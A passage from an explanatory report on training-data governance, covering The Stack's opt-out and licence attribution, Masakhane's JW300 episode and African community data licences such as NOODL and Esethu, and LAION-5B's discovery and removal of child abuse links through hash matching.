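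Some developers complained about the delays. AverseABFun wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that the first request in the newer queue had gone unanswered for over a year. Code could also stay in circulation after a request succeeded. arborelia found in *Legal issue(s)* that v2.1 no longer contained the repositories in question, but that Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, which contained them. BigCode had trained its StarCoder2 models on v2.0.1.

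In 2026 Hugging Face released The Stack v3, a new copy of GitHub as it stood in August 2025. The full corpus covers 224 million repositories. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an August 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Hugging Face's own code research team made the dataset, rather than BigCode. The dataset includes unlicensed files, and developers can still opt out. Hugging Face says it will remove opted-out repositories before each patch release, but gives no timetable.

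Updates resumed in 2026, but the volunteers who had helped design the opt-out no longer ran the dataset. Version 3 would also change the outcome for Ana, because its training set keeps only one file from each group of near-identical files, normally the one from the repository with the most stars (users' marks of approval). The full corpus keeps them all, including Ben's.

### Did BigCode exclude licences that require credit?

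BigCode's documents are inconsistent about attribution clauses, which require anyone who reuses code to credit its author. Hughes and colleagues write that the project kept only licences without such a clause, because it could not guarantee that a model would credit the code it had learned from. Yet under the terms of use, anyone who downloads The Stack must respect attribution clauses.

The lists of accepted licences in the paper by Kocetkov and colleagues show that the terms of use are right on this point and the governance card is wrong. The lists include MIT, Apache, BSD and Creative Commons Attribution, all of which require some form of credit or notice. The paper also gives repository counts for the 20 licences detected most often on GitHub. Among the permissive ones, those that require credit cover about 18 million repositories, while the two that do not, Unlicense and CC0, cover under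 0.7 million. BigCode would have lost nearly all of its data if it had followed the rule in its governance card.

The Stack records the source of every file, so people who use the dataset can find out whom to credit. A model trained on it produces code with no such record, which makes attribution a real problem. In the NixOS thread, one contributor considered this a plain violation of the MIT licence, while another thought the licence clearly permitted training.

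BigCode responded with a search tool for code that StarCoder generates. Li and colleagues describe a quick check for whether the generated code appears in the training data, followed by a fuller search for likely sources. The fuller search uses BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The user can then open the original file and check its licence. The tool works best for close copies, and only if the user searches. Someone running StarCoder on their own computer can ignore it.

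### Finding names and passwords

Programmers sometimes leave email addresses, passwords or access keys in public code. A model can memorise these and reproduce them in its output, so BigCode tried to remove them before training, whether or not anyone had opted out.

For SantaCoder, 12 volunteers marked personal details in 400 samples of code to measure how well software could find them. BigCode found that neither simple pattern-matching nor commercial products worked well enough. For StarCoder, it therefore trained its own detector on 12,000 samples of code, in which paid crowd workers had marked 22,950 items. The project chose its contractor partly because most others were not open enough about wages, and it set pay to match the buying power of $16.50 an hour in the United States.

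The detector reached an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal information, and recall is the share of all the personal information that the detector flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score weights false alarms and missed items equally, but missed items are worse for privacy. A false alarm spoils a line of training data, while a missed password could let someone into a computer system. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of 90%, but so does one with 95% precision and about 86% recall, which misses 14 items in every hundred instead of ten. At either rate, a corpus of this size would still contain many secrets after cleaning.

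BigCode used the detector on StarCoder's training data and released the cleaned version separately. The Stack can still contain personal details, according to its dataset card. Hugging Face did much the same with v3, cleaning the training set but not the full corpus. Because the labelled samples make real secrets easy to find, researchers need BigCode's approval to see them.

### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

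Removing a repository from The Stack is simple because the dataset records where each file came from. During training, each piece of code slightly changes a huge number of the model's weights, millions of other files change the same ones, and the model contains no record of which file caused which change. No separate part of the model holds Ana's tide calculator, so BigCode can't remove it by deleting that part.

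The reliable way to remove the code's influence from a trained model is to train the model again without it. Training StarCoderBase, the model from which BigCode made StarCoder, took 320,256 hours of processor time, or about 26 days on 512 specialised chips. Retraining after every batch of removal requests would be far too expensive for a project like BigCode.

Developers therefore had to opt out before training began. BigCode trained StarCoder on v1.2 of the dataset and StarCoder2 on v2.0.1, so requests made after February and October 2023 respectively had no effect on those models. The terms of use require downloaders to update their copy of the dataset, but not to retrain or withdraw models they have already trained on it.

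## Who can give consent for a language?

BigCode could let developers withdraw their code because every repository belongs to an account, but nobody owns a language in that way. A few speakers can record enough speech to improve software for millions of others, and a company can sell the result back to all of them. Masakhane and the groups around it have tried several ways to decide who has to agree to such uses. Some groups ask each speaker, and others use licences under which wealthy users owe something to the community that supplied the data. These licences are new and hardly anyone has used them yet.

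### How Masakhane works

Masakhane grew out of the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African AI researchers. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper by the group, sets out three goals: to build a community of language researchers in Africa, to create data and tools for African languages, and to learn how to run a research project across a continent. Members call their method participatory research. Speakers, translators and engineers share the tasks, and those who do the work are credited as authors on the papers.

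The group's 2020 paper lists ∀, the mathematical symbol meaning "for all", as its first author to represent the whole community. The other names follow in random order. A longer paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), has 47 named authors. They came from universities, start-ups and Google Research, but also from South Africa's Parliament and a college of dental technology in Enugu, Nigeria.

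In the early translation work, a participant chose a language, opened a shared program on one of Google's free machines, and downloaded sentences in that language paired with English ones. The program trained a translation model on the pairs, and the participant published the code and the score. People without their own hardware could therefore contribute a result for their language. Most of the models were starting points for later research, not finished products.

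*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), a review of the past decade, finds that projects have struggled to sustain real participation at scale. It also finds that researchers often ask communities for a great deal of labelling work without giving them credit, money or a say over the models to match.

The Masakhane African Languages Hub, the grant-making body that now works alongside the volunteers, supports Masakhane's *Build African language datasets, the right way*, a playbook for people who collect data, with templates for consent forms, licences and governance. It comes in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili, French and Portuguese, and has a companion app that records speech and text offline for places with poor connections. The templates mostly help a project to ask each contributor properly. They can't settle who should decide for everyone else who speaks the language.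 Masakhane had a more basic problem in its early years, when much of its data came from people it had not asked.

### The JW300 case

Machine translation needs parallel text, which is the same sentences aligned in two languages, and many African languages had very little of it. *JW300* (Agić and Vulić, 2019) supplied a large amount, taken from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. It covered more than 300 languages, with an average of around 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), over 100 of the languages were African, and only the Bible provided more African-language text.

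Agić and Vulić's conference poster lists the main contents of JW300 as the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, though people often describe the corpus as a collection of Bible translations. The poster also gives the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", which suggests something close to a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. Later researchers left out this qualification. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), for example, describes the corpus as freely available for all non-commercial use.

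JW300 became central to Masakhane's translation work. Hackett, of the library organisation EIFL, recounts what happened next as participants described it at a conference in January 2023. As interest in the project grew, Masakhane sought legal advice from CIPIT, a centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. CIPIT found a copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website that expressly prohibited text and data mining. It then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, but the Witnesses refused.

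Masakhane stopped using the dataset but kept the models it had already trained. The corpus also disappeared from OPUS, the public library of translated text where many researchers got it. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), an audit of more than twenty families of African-language corpora, links that removal to a legal audit that confirmed a breach of the website's terms. The removal must have happened by June 2022, because *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos, 2022) already describes JW300 as unavailable for lack of permission. Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos built their own corpus from the news sites of Voice of America, whose output is in the public domain.

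The refusal was clearer than the legal position. Hackett explains that researchers in the United States might have relied on fair use, but Kenya's exception is narrower and Ghana has no comparable one. A project with members in 30 countries could not easily choose to work under the law that suited it best.

Copyright gave the decision to the Witnesses, an American religious organisation. It is fair that a publisher should control its own magazines, but the people whose languages they were written in had no say, either when the researchers copied the text or when the Witnesses refused. Kathleen Siminyu, a Masakhane researcher, said at the conference that the loss had left a gap in the community.

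Masakhane's later projects relied more on data its members made themselves. In one, they translated scientific papers into six African languages. In another, MasakhaNER, they marked the names of people, places and organisations in text. MakerereNLP gathered text and speech in languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya, partly from volunteers who donated voice recordings. Once the community was making its own data, it had to choose the terms for sharing it.

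### The argument over open licences

Most Masakhane projects chose CC BY, a standard Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse that credits the source. MakerereNLP used CC BY-SA, which adds a share-alike rule that anyone who publishes an adapted version must do so on the same terms. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) point out that a company can build a product from the MakerereNLP recordings and charge for it, and that its customers may include the people who donated their voices. This criticism comes from within Masakhane, which Marivate co-founded.

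Okorie and Omino (2025) develop the objection in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. An open licence gives everyone the same rights, but a dataset is worth far more to a firm that already has computers, engineers and customers. They illustrate this with a story drawn from conversations with African researchers. A group builds a dataset in 20 languages, and its funder releases it under CC0, which gives up all rights. A global technology company then uses it to build a translation tool that local schools and start-ups can't afford. The story doesn't record a particular case, but CC0 would allow what happens in it.

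The speed of rich companies makes the imbalance worse. In *noodl*, an assessment for the think tank Open Future, Tarkowski (2026) argues that a rich company can combine a local dataset with its own data and reach African customers before local developers have raised any money. Funders also limit the choice of licence, since many require CC0. Okorie found at a workshop that many researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a South African speech dataset, argues that naming a standard open licence is not enough, and that a project should also explain how it handles consent and community benefit.

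Supporters of open licensing worry about enclosure, a word that once meant fencing off common land. They see data that anyone may use as a shared resource, and they think conditions on some users start to turn it into private property. Tarkowski reports that the drafters of a new African licence faced this objection from advocates of openness. He rejects it because everyone can still use the data and only some users owe anything in return.

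The critics' point is stronger than that reply allows, because a company that copies a dataset, unlike one that takes land, leaves just as much for everyone else. Keeping the company out helps local developers only if its product would otherwise have taken their customers, and it may make speakers wait longer for software in their language. So far, both sides have argued about these market effects with reasoning and examples but very little measurement.

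Restrictions also make data harder to combine. As van Gassen notes, nobody can publish a single dataset that mixes CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC material, since one licence permits commercial use and the other forbids it. If a language has only a few small datasets, researchers may be unable to publish the one useful collection they could have assembled. Okorie and Omino accept that another licence adds to the confusion, but they don't think this justifies leaving the unfairness alone.

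Some communities prefer full openness. A Kenyan team spent a year collecting 30,000 sentences in each of three languages, Kidawida, Kalenjin and Dholuo. The recordings are available under CC0 on Mozilla Common Voice, a website where people donate voice recordings. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025), the team's report, encourages developers to build with the recordings and says many people were keen to contribute because they wanted to preserve and promote their languages.

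### One speaker's consent and a community's control

The African Languages Lab, a separate project from Masakhane's Hub, is an example of careful individual consent. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a platform on which contributors explicitly agree to three uses of their data: dataset creation, model training and open distribution. They can withdraw their consent at any time, but open distribution weakens that right because the Lab can't delete copies that other people hold.

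Even perfect individual consent covers only the people who take part. If one speaker of a language refuses and another agrees, developers can still build software that will affect both. Supporters of data sovereignty therefore want the community to decide as a group how others use its language.

An important precursor is the Kaitiakitanga licence of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand. *Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship. As Tarkowski describes the licence, the organisation acts as a guardian of the data, and benefits should flow back to the people it came from. The licence's drafters wrote that by simply open-sourcing their data "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world".

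Guardianship requires a guardian whom people accept. A Māori broadcaster can reasonably claim that role, but it is much less obvious who could speak for the roughly 19 million people who use isiXhosa as a first or second language. A group decision can also override individuals, including a speaker who would be happy for anyone to use her recordings.

On Mozilla's newer Data Collective platform, the people who contribute a dataset decide how others may license and use it, according to *Vavanagi* (2026), a paper on a similar community-run effort for the Hula language of Papua New Guinea. These contributors may be a small part of the community.

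A group that included Masakhane members produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Esethu Framework* that the group could not release the data because there was no African-centred licence that would have benefited the people who made it.

### The NOODL licence, clause by clause

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) was an attempt to supply one. Okorie and Omino led the work, with the Data Science Law Lab, CIPIT and Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria research group. According to CIPIT's *NOODL* page, the licence launched in September 2024 at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar. NOODL lets everyone use the data, but on conditions that depend on geography. An older Creative Commons licence, listed in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue, granted rights only within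 developing nations.

CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises its five sections:

1. **Definitions.** The dataset provider is whoever grants the rights. A standard recipient is a citizen and resident of a developing country, which Tarkowski explains as any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income.
2. **Scope.** Recipients in developing countries may use, change and share the data within those countries without paying. The provider cannot revoke this permission while they keep to the terms. Anyone they pass the data to receives the same rights, and they may not add restrictions of their own.
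3. **Conditions.** Users must keep the credits. Those in developing countries must share adapted versions under NOODL or a compatible licence, and must check where a recipient is before sending data to a richer country. Users outside developing countries must pay royalties or provide some other benefit before they use the data.
4. **Liability.** The provider supplies the data as it is, with no promise that it is accurate, and limits its liability for damage.
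5. **Termination.** A user who breaks the terms loses the rights, but regains them by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to adjust.

The benefit in the third section does not have to be money. Okorie and Omino suggest access to computers, or a joint project in which the people who made the dataset help build the product. The provider decides what to ask for. NOODL also comes with a "split sheet", a form on which contributors agree at the start what each of them did and what percentage is theirs. This could prevent many later arguments about who should be paid.

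It is unclear whether NOODL allows users in developing countries to sell what they make in their own countries. Okorie and Omino write that these users may sell only outside Africa and the developing world, and CIPIT's summary agrees, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. The question matters a good deal to African start-ups, which NOODL is supposed to help.

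The first project to use NOODL was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which has about five million speakers in Kenya. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the project. The people who worked on the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves.

### Esethu and its ten hours of isiXhosa

Lelapa AI, a South African AI company, disagreed with how NOODL grouped countries. During the consultation, some of its people argued that Africa should be treated separately from everywhere else, because the developing world also includes rich and powerful countries. Lelapa AI then wrote its own licence, Esethu, which took ideas from both NOODL and Kaitiakitanga.

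Esethu allows anyone to use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users must ask for a separate licence and pay a fee, which Lelapa AI waives for African entities. Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

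Esethu is much more specific than NOODL about the benefit. Under the commercial agreement, all proceeds must fund more datasets in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, in other African languages. Speakers benefit through paid recording work and, in time, through better software.

The first dataset under Esethu contains ten hours of speech. Eight people, four men and four women, read aloud from a South African government magazine and were paid for it. Rajab and colleagues used part of the recordings to fine-tune a speech recognition model from Meta, then measured its word error rate:

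word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

The rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the data is evidently usable.

The business model is less well supported. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from ten hours to 893 within a year. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and rises by 20% each quarter. Revenue over twelve months would then total 3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%), or about 16% of the original cost. At the same cost per hour, this would pay for less than two more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would require much higher revenue or much cheaper recording.

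### Three users, two licences

Suppose a start-up in Nairobi, a technology company in Shenzhen and a company in California each want to build and sell a voice assistant. Only the Nairobi start-up has African shareholders. All three want the Dholuo speech licensed under NOODL and the isiXhosa speech licensed under Esethu.

| Company | Dholuo speech (NOODL) | isiXhosa speech (Esethu) |
|---|---|---|
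| Nairobi | Owes no benefit; may or may not be allowed to sell in Kenya | Must request a commercial licence; pays no fee |
| Shenzhen | Owes no benefit, as of April 2026 | Must request a commercial licence and pay |
| California | Must provide the benefit the community asks for before using the data | Must request a commercial licence and pay |

The Nairobi start-up could sell its Dholuo assistant in Los Angeles but not in Kisumu, where many of the speakers live, according to Okorie and Omino. Tarkowski's reading would allow sales in both cities. A cautious founder would want a written answer from the provider before selling. Esethu is simpler for this company, which only has to apply and show that it is African.

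NOODL favors the Shenzhen company. The World Bank did not class China as high-income when Tarkowski wrote, so a Chinese firm with thousands of engineers got the same terms as the start-up. Tarkowski calls this a weakness, since concentrated power is as much a concern with Chinese companies as with American ones. The World Bank revises its list every year, but even if China were reclassified as high-income, the five-year grace period would delay any duty to provide a benefit. Esethu avoids the problem by charging every commercial user that is not African.

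Under NOODL, the California company has to find out what the Dholuo community wants and provide it before starting work. A Californian student with no plan to sell anything has to do the same, because the duty depends on where users are, not what they do. A Kenyan studying in California might also owe a benefit, since the standard terms are for people who are both citizens and residents of a developing country. Under Esethu, both students could use the isiXhosa data for free.

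Esethu looks fairer in these cases and easier to apply. Its weakness is that African companies of every size pay nothing, while a small firm in, say, Bolivia has to pay. NOODL would treat that firm better.

For Dholuo, the California company can also avoid NOODL by downloading the Kenyan team's CC0 recordings from Common Voice, without asking or paying anyone. These recordings may not suit its purpose as well as DhoNam does, but a community has less bargaining power when similar data is already free.

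### What happened in the first eighteen months

Very few datasets use the NOODL licence. In April 2026 Tarkowski described it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. That may be a slight undercount, since *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African term lists in several languages, also adopts it. Tarkowski thinks the licence matters more as an experiment than for its number of users, and notes that its drafters don't necessarily intend it to spread widely.

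He has two main criticisms besides the treatment of China. The first is that nobody has worked out in enough detail what the benefits should be, and users have few examples to go by. The second is that the licence doesn't require the provider to consult the community about what to ask for, though its drafters hope providers will. A university or company could therefore apply NOODL to a dataset, set the benefit without asking the community, and collect it. The Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned the assessment, had itself helped to fund NOODL.

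Enforcement is the harder problem. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone sue them. They suggest that governments set a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. Tarkowski thinks the licence needs a trusted institution to manage access on the community's behalf. Gated access would help because the provider could at least see who was requesting the data, but someone would have to review the requests.

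No court case or published payment yet shows that either licence can make a large company share its gains. For now, the licences probably work best on companies that want a good relationship with the community or have cautious lawyers.

### AfirkaLLM and the consent of people who write web pages

Data Science for Social Impact, the Pretoria group that helped develop NOODL, has since collected text very differently for AfirkaLLM, its project to build open datasets and models for 40 African languages. The project needs far more text than a few workshops can produce.

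Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (October 2026) reports that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, the web archive that BigScience also used, are in African languages. Some of the shortage comes from software mislabelling pages, such as marking a Hausa page as Arabic, and some from pages the crawler never visited. To help the crawler find more of these missing pages, 85 contributors in 19 countries proposed 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points.

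The next crawl included 343,000 more pages in African languages. Pages in Setswana increased by 279% and pages in Luganda by 160%. The group credits the campaign, which probably helped, but the archive may also have changed how it chose pages in other ways. The team then combined filtered pages with existing open collections to produce 18.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 256 languages. Five of those languages made up two-thirds of the tokens.

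The volunteers' knowledge of local websites was valuable, but a person who suggests a newspaper's web address cannot consent for the newspaper or for the readers who commented on its articles. The project's account does not mention asking the writers for consent, though the project does record the licence and origin of every source, which will help if someone later objects.

The new pages also went into Common Crawl, where any company can use them. A California firm would owe a benefit for using ten minutes of speech licensed under NOODL, but it can use all of this text without owing the speakers anything. The campaign may have done more than any licence to get African languages into commercial models, though on terms that NOODL's drafters consider unfair.

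The two approaches are easier to reconcile if projects treat speech and web text differently. A recording can identify the speaker, and asking for consent adds little work because a project that makes recordings already has to deal with each speaker. The eight isiXhosa readers agreed to take part and were paid, and the DhoNam workers chose their own licence. Asking everyone behind millions of web pages is close to impossible, as BigScience found with its own crawled text. A project could still ask the owners of the sites its volunteers nominate. With 700 addresses and 85 people, each person would have had to send about eight messages.

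## What happens when illegal images are found in a dataset that has already been copied?

In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION took the dataset offline the day before the report came out and published a corrected version eight months later. By then other people had copied the dataset and trained image generators on it, and LAION had to rely on them to correct their copies.

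### Links, captions and filters

LAION-5B is a table in which each row gives an image's web address, caption, size and a few automatic scores, including one for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. To train a model, users run a program that downloads the images from the original websites, so anyone who downloaded the full collection also downloaded the illegal images.

LAION's leaders knew the dataset might contain links to illegal images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) quotes a 2021 Discord message in which the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that they had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

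The filters relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. For an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, the software used CLIP to tag images as explicit, uncertain or unlikely to be explicit. It then dropped explicit or uncertain images if their captions mentioned children or if CLIP associated them with children. Schuhmann (2021) explains in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* that this also discarded many harmless images, which the team accepted because it had plenty more.

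For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues again used CLIP to filter out illegal content. They kept other explicit images, about 3% of the total, and tagged them so that users could leave them out. They also recommended the dataset only for academic research and encouraged users to report harmful content the filters had missed.

LAION would have done better to check its images against the lists of hashes that child-safety organisations keep. These hashes are digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so software can recognise an image without anyone looking at it. An exact hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches slightly altered copies. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, says LAION could have filtered out every known image if it had consulted one of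 these organisations. According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), AI developers can get access to the lists but the general public cannot. Volunteers would therefore probably have to apply through their project.

### What the Stanford study counted

Thiel started work in September 2023, after an outsider noticed worrying content in the dataset and failed to get anyone to act. The first links he tested produced no matches, so he checked a much larger selection with PhotoDNA and other tools. The researchers did not view the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may lawfully examine such material, confirmed matches where it could. The team reported the links to the Centre and to its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing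 and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Thiel published the results as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). News reports and LAION's own announcement have since given three different totals, which measure different things:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,008 | Items in the Stanford study that outside experts validated |
| 2,236 | Links LAION later removed because they matched lists of known or suspected material, whether or not the links still worked |
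| 3,226 | All the items the Stanford study suspected |

Thiel considered his figures a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, but people who built their collections earlier may have downloaded those images. He guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION (2024) calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. The bound applies only to images on the lists LAION received, which cannot include images that nobody has reported. LAION also compared exact hashes, which miss altered copies.

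### Why volunteers would probably miss it

Dividing 5.85 billion entries by 2,236 gives about one suspected link in 2.6 million. If volunteers check a random sample of *n* entries, their chance of coming across at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/2,600,000)ⁿ

LAION's members had checked 3,456 entries of LAION-400M by hand. If that dataset had the same rate of illegal links, they had about a 0.13% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to check about 7.8 million entries, which a hundred volunteers could do in three days at one image a second, eight hours a day. On average, they would find three illegal images, which most of them could not lawfully view, and more than 2,200 would remain.

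Samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. The hand check found 12 explicit images, eight of which the automatic tagger had missed. That rate suggests close to a million untagged explicit images in all of LAION-400M, though eight is too few for a precise estimate. Schuhmann thought the tagging errors didn't matter because explicit images made up less than 1% of the sample. But the filter for images of children examined only images tagged as explicit or uncertain, so an image the tagger missed could escape both checks.

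### Withdrawal and repair

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete or clean their copies. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that European privacy law required this material to be deleted immediately.

LAION had learned of the study from Bloomberg, and complained that Stanford should have warned it first, as security researchers normally do when they find a flaw. The complaint was fair, since Thiel had been working on the study for months and confirmed that he had not contacted LAION. But reporting a problem directly had not worked well either. A user flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face in August 2022, and one of the dataset's engineers took seven months to reply.

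To repair the dataset, LAION collected hash lists from outside experts between February and April 2024. It had already computed hashes for its images in early 2023, to stop anyone from tampering with the dataset by swapping pictures, so it could check the lists against those hashes without opening any links.

The lists matched very different numbers of links. The Canadian Centre supplied 14 million hashes, which matched 1,129 links. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that LAION was already working with, supplied 2.2 million, which matched only 18. Thiel's own list matched 1,714. These add up to more than 2,236 because the lists overlap. If LAION had consulted only its existing partner, it would have found less than 1% of the links it eventually removed. Thiel's advice to consult a child-safety organisation was sound, but a project may need to consult several.

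Republishing the dataset created another danger, because anyone who compared the old and new versions could see which links LAION had removed and so get a list of illegal images. Thiel had not found a good way around this and told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched". LAION hid the illegal links by removing tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

The corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 in two versions. The research version leaves out about 65 million entries, and the "research-safe" version leaves out 176 million, including most of the explicit images. Both have gated access, and users must give their affiliation.

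### Existing copies and trained models

A laboratory with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version, without downloading the whole dataset again. BigCode makes updating a condition of using The Stack, but LAION could only urge people to update.

It is unclear how many did. Some researchers have moved to the new version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), for example, used it to build a set of 19 million captioned images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive images from LAION-5B, as still widely used to train image models. Some of these users may have a corrected copy, since LAION also cleaned its derived datasets.

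Withdrawn datasets often stay in use. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes six such "zombie datasets". But use can fall over time. After MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces, was withdrawn, researchers found 21 GitHub projects using it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. Neither count includes private use.

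As with The Stack, correcting the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Kale and colleagues add that whoever finds the problem may struggle to get another developer to retrain a model. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version with few safeguards. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told O'Brien and Hadero (2023) in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

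Runway, which had released that version, removed it from Hugging Face the day before Re-LAION-5B appeared. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher had asked Runway days earlier why it was still available, though the company said the removal was planned.

It is also uncertain how much the illegal images contributed to what these models can do. According to the Stanford study, they likely had some influence, but a model trained without the 2,236 links could still produce abuse images because it can combine what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Removing most of the explicit material, as the research-safe version does, probably reduces this ability more than removing the links alone.

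It can be hard to rule out that a smaller model learned from illegal images. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns that PLIP, a model for pathology images, may have done so because its training set included 32,000 images from LAION-5B. If illegal links were as common among those images as in LAION-5B overall, the chance of finding even one would be about 1%, and it is probably lower because PLIP's developers were looking for medical images. If the developers kept their list of links, they could settle the question by checking it against the hash lists.

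### Children's photographs and other private data

Ordinary private photographs are a much more common problem. Human Rights Watch reports in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) that it found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some with details that made the children easy to identify. It had examined fewer than 6,000 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. The dataset almost certainly contains photographs of many more children, but these results can't be scaled up to the whole dataset because the organisation was presumably looking for such pictures.

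LAION removed the 399 links Human Rights Watch sent, although it said that only some of them contained private information. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a person found their own medical records through the dataset, one of the dataset's authors replied that LAION was "not hosting any of these images" and that the website was responsible. LAION did not host the images, but it could still have deleted the link.

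Hong and colleagues studied CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B built by a different group. Many of its 12.8 billion entries are also in LAION-5B, but LAION's corrections did not carry over, even for links the two datasets shared. People had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times. CommonPool's makers supplied software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images with real faces. They also found passport and credit card numbers in the dataset.

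### Did openness help?

Thiel and Human Rights Watch could examine LAION-5B only because it was public. Child-safety organisations could also use its links to find the illegal images and work to get them taken down.

Closed datasets can lack this advantage. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, describes how Amazon scanned its training data in 2025 and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports. NCMEC called them "inactionable" because they contained so little information about the source. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that many were also false alarms. However, Amazon removed the suspected material before training its models, whereas LAION's users had no hash-checked version until 2024.

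Making a dataset public also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it for illegal images. The NudeNet dataset, which researchers use to build software that detects nudity, had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of its 700,000 images were known or suspected abuse material or other harmful images of minors. By the time the Centre checked, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a tool trained on it.

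LAION-5B was public for at least 16 months before the Stanford report. Openness helped outsiders find the illegal images, but it also gave people time to copy the dataset. LAION could have had most of the benefit of outside scrutiny without the copies by first giving access only to child-safety organisations and a few outside researchers, then releasing the dataset publicly once they had finished checking it.

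### A procedure for the next dataset

The case supports four steps for a project that plans to publish links or images from the web:

1. Compare the data with hash lists from several specialist organisations before release, and again as the lists grow. Lists cannot catch unreported images, so the project also needs software that judges the image itself. OpenAI (2026) published documentation in November for a classifier of this kind, designed for use in child-safety systems.
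2. Publish a contact for reports, with a named person and a deadline for replying. People must also feel safe using it. When a German photographer asked LAION to exclude his pictures, LAION sent him a bill for $979, and the dispute ended up in court.
3. Number each version and keep hashes of every item, so that the project can check new lists quickly. A withdrawn version needs a notice at its old address. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset and proposes that hosts display a report there with the reasons and instructions for existing users.
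4. Collect a contact address from everyone who downloads the dataset, and write to them when a version becomes unsafe. In 2023 LAION had to rely on its website and the press. The sign-up form for Re-LAION-5B could help it reach users directly next time, though not people who get their copy from someone else.

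## Do licences that forbid harmful uses prevent harm?

Licences that forbid harmful uses probably influence companies and researchers who read the terms and have something to lose, but there is little evidence that they stop people who intend harm. BigScience wrote an influential early example for its BLOOM model in 2022, and tens of thousands of models now carry similar terms. But no developer appears to have sued over a breach, and it is doubtful that one would win.

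### How the licence works

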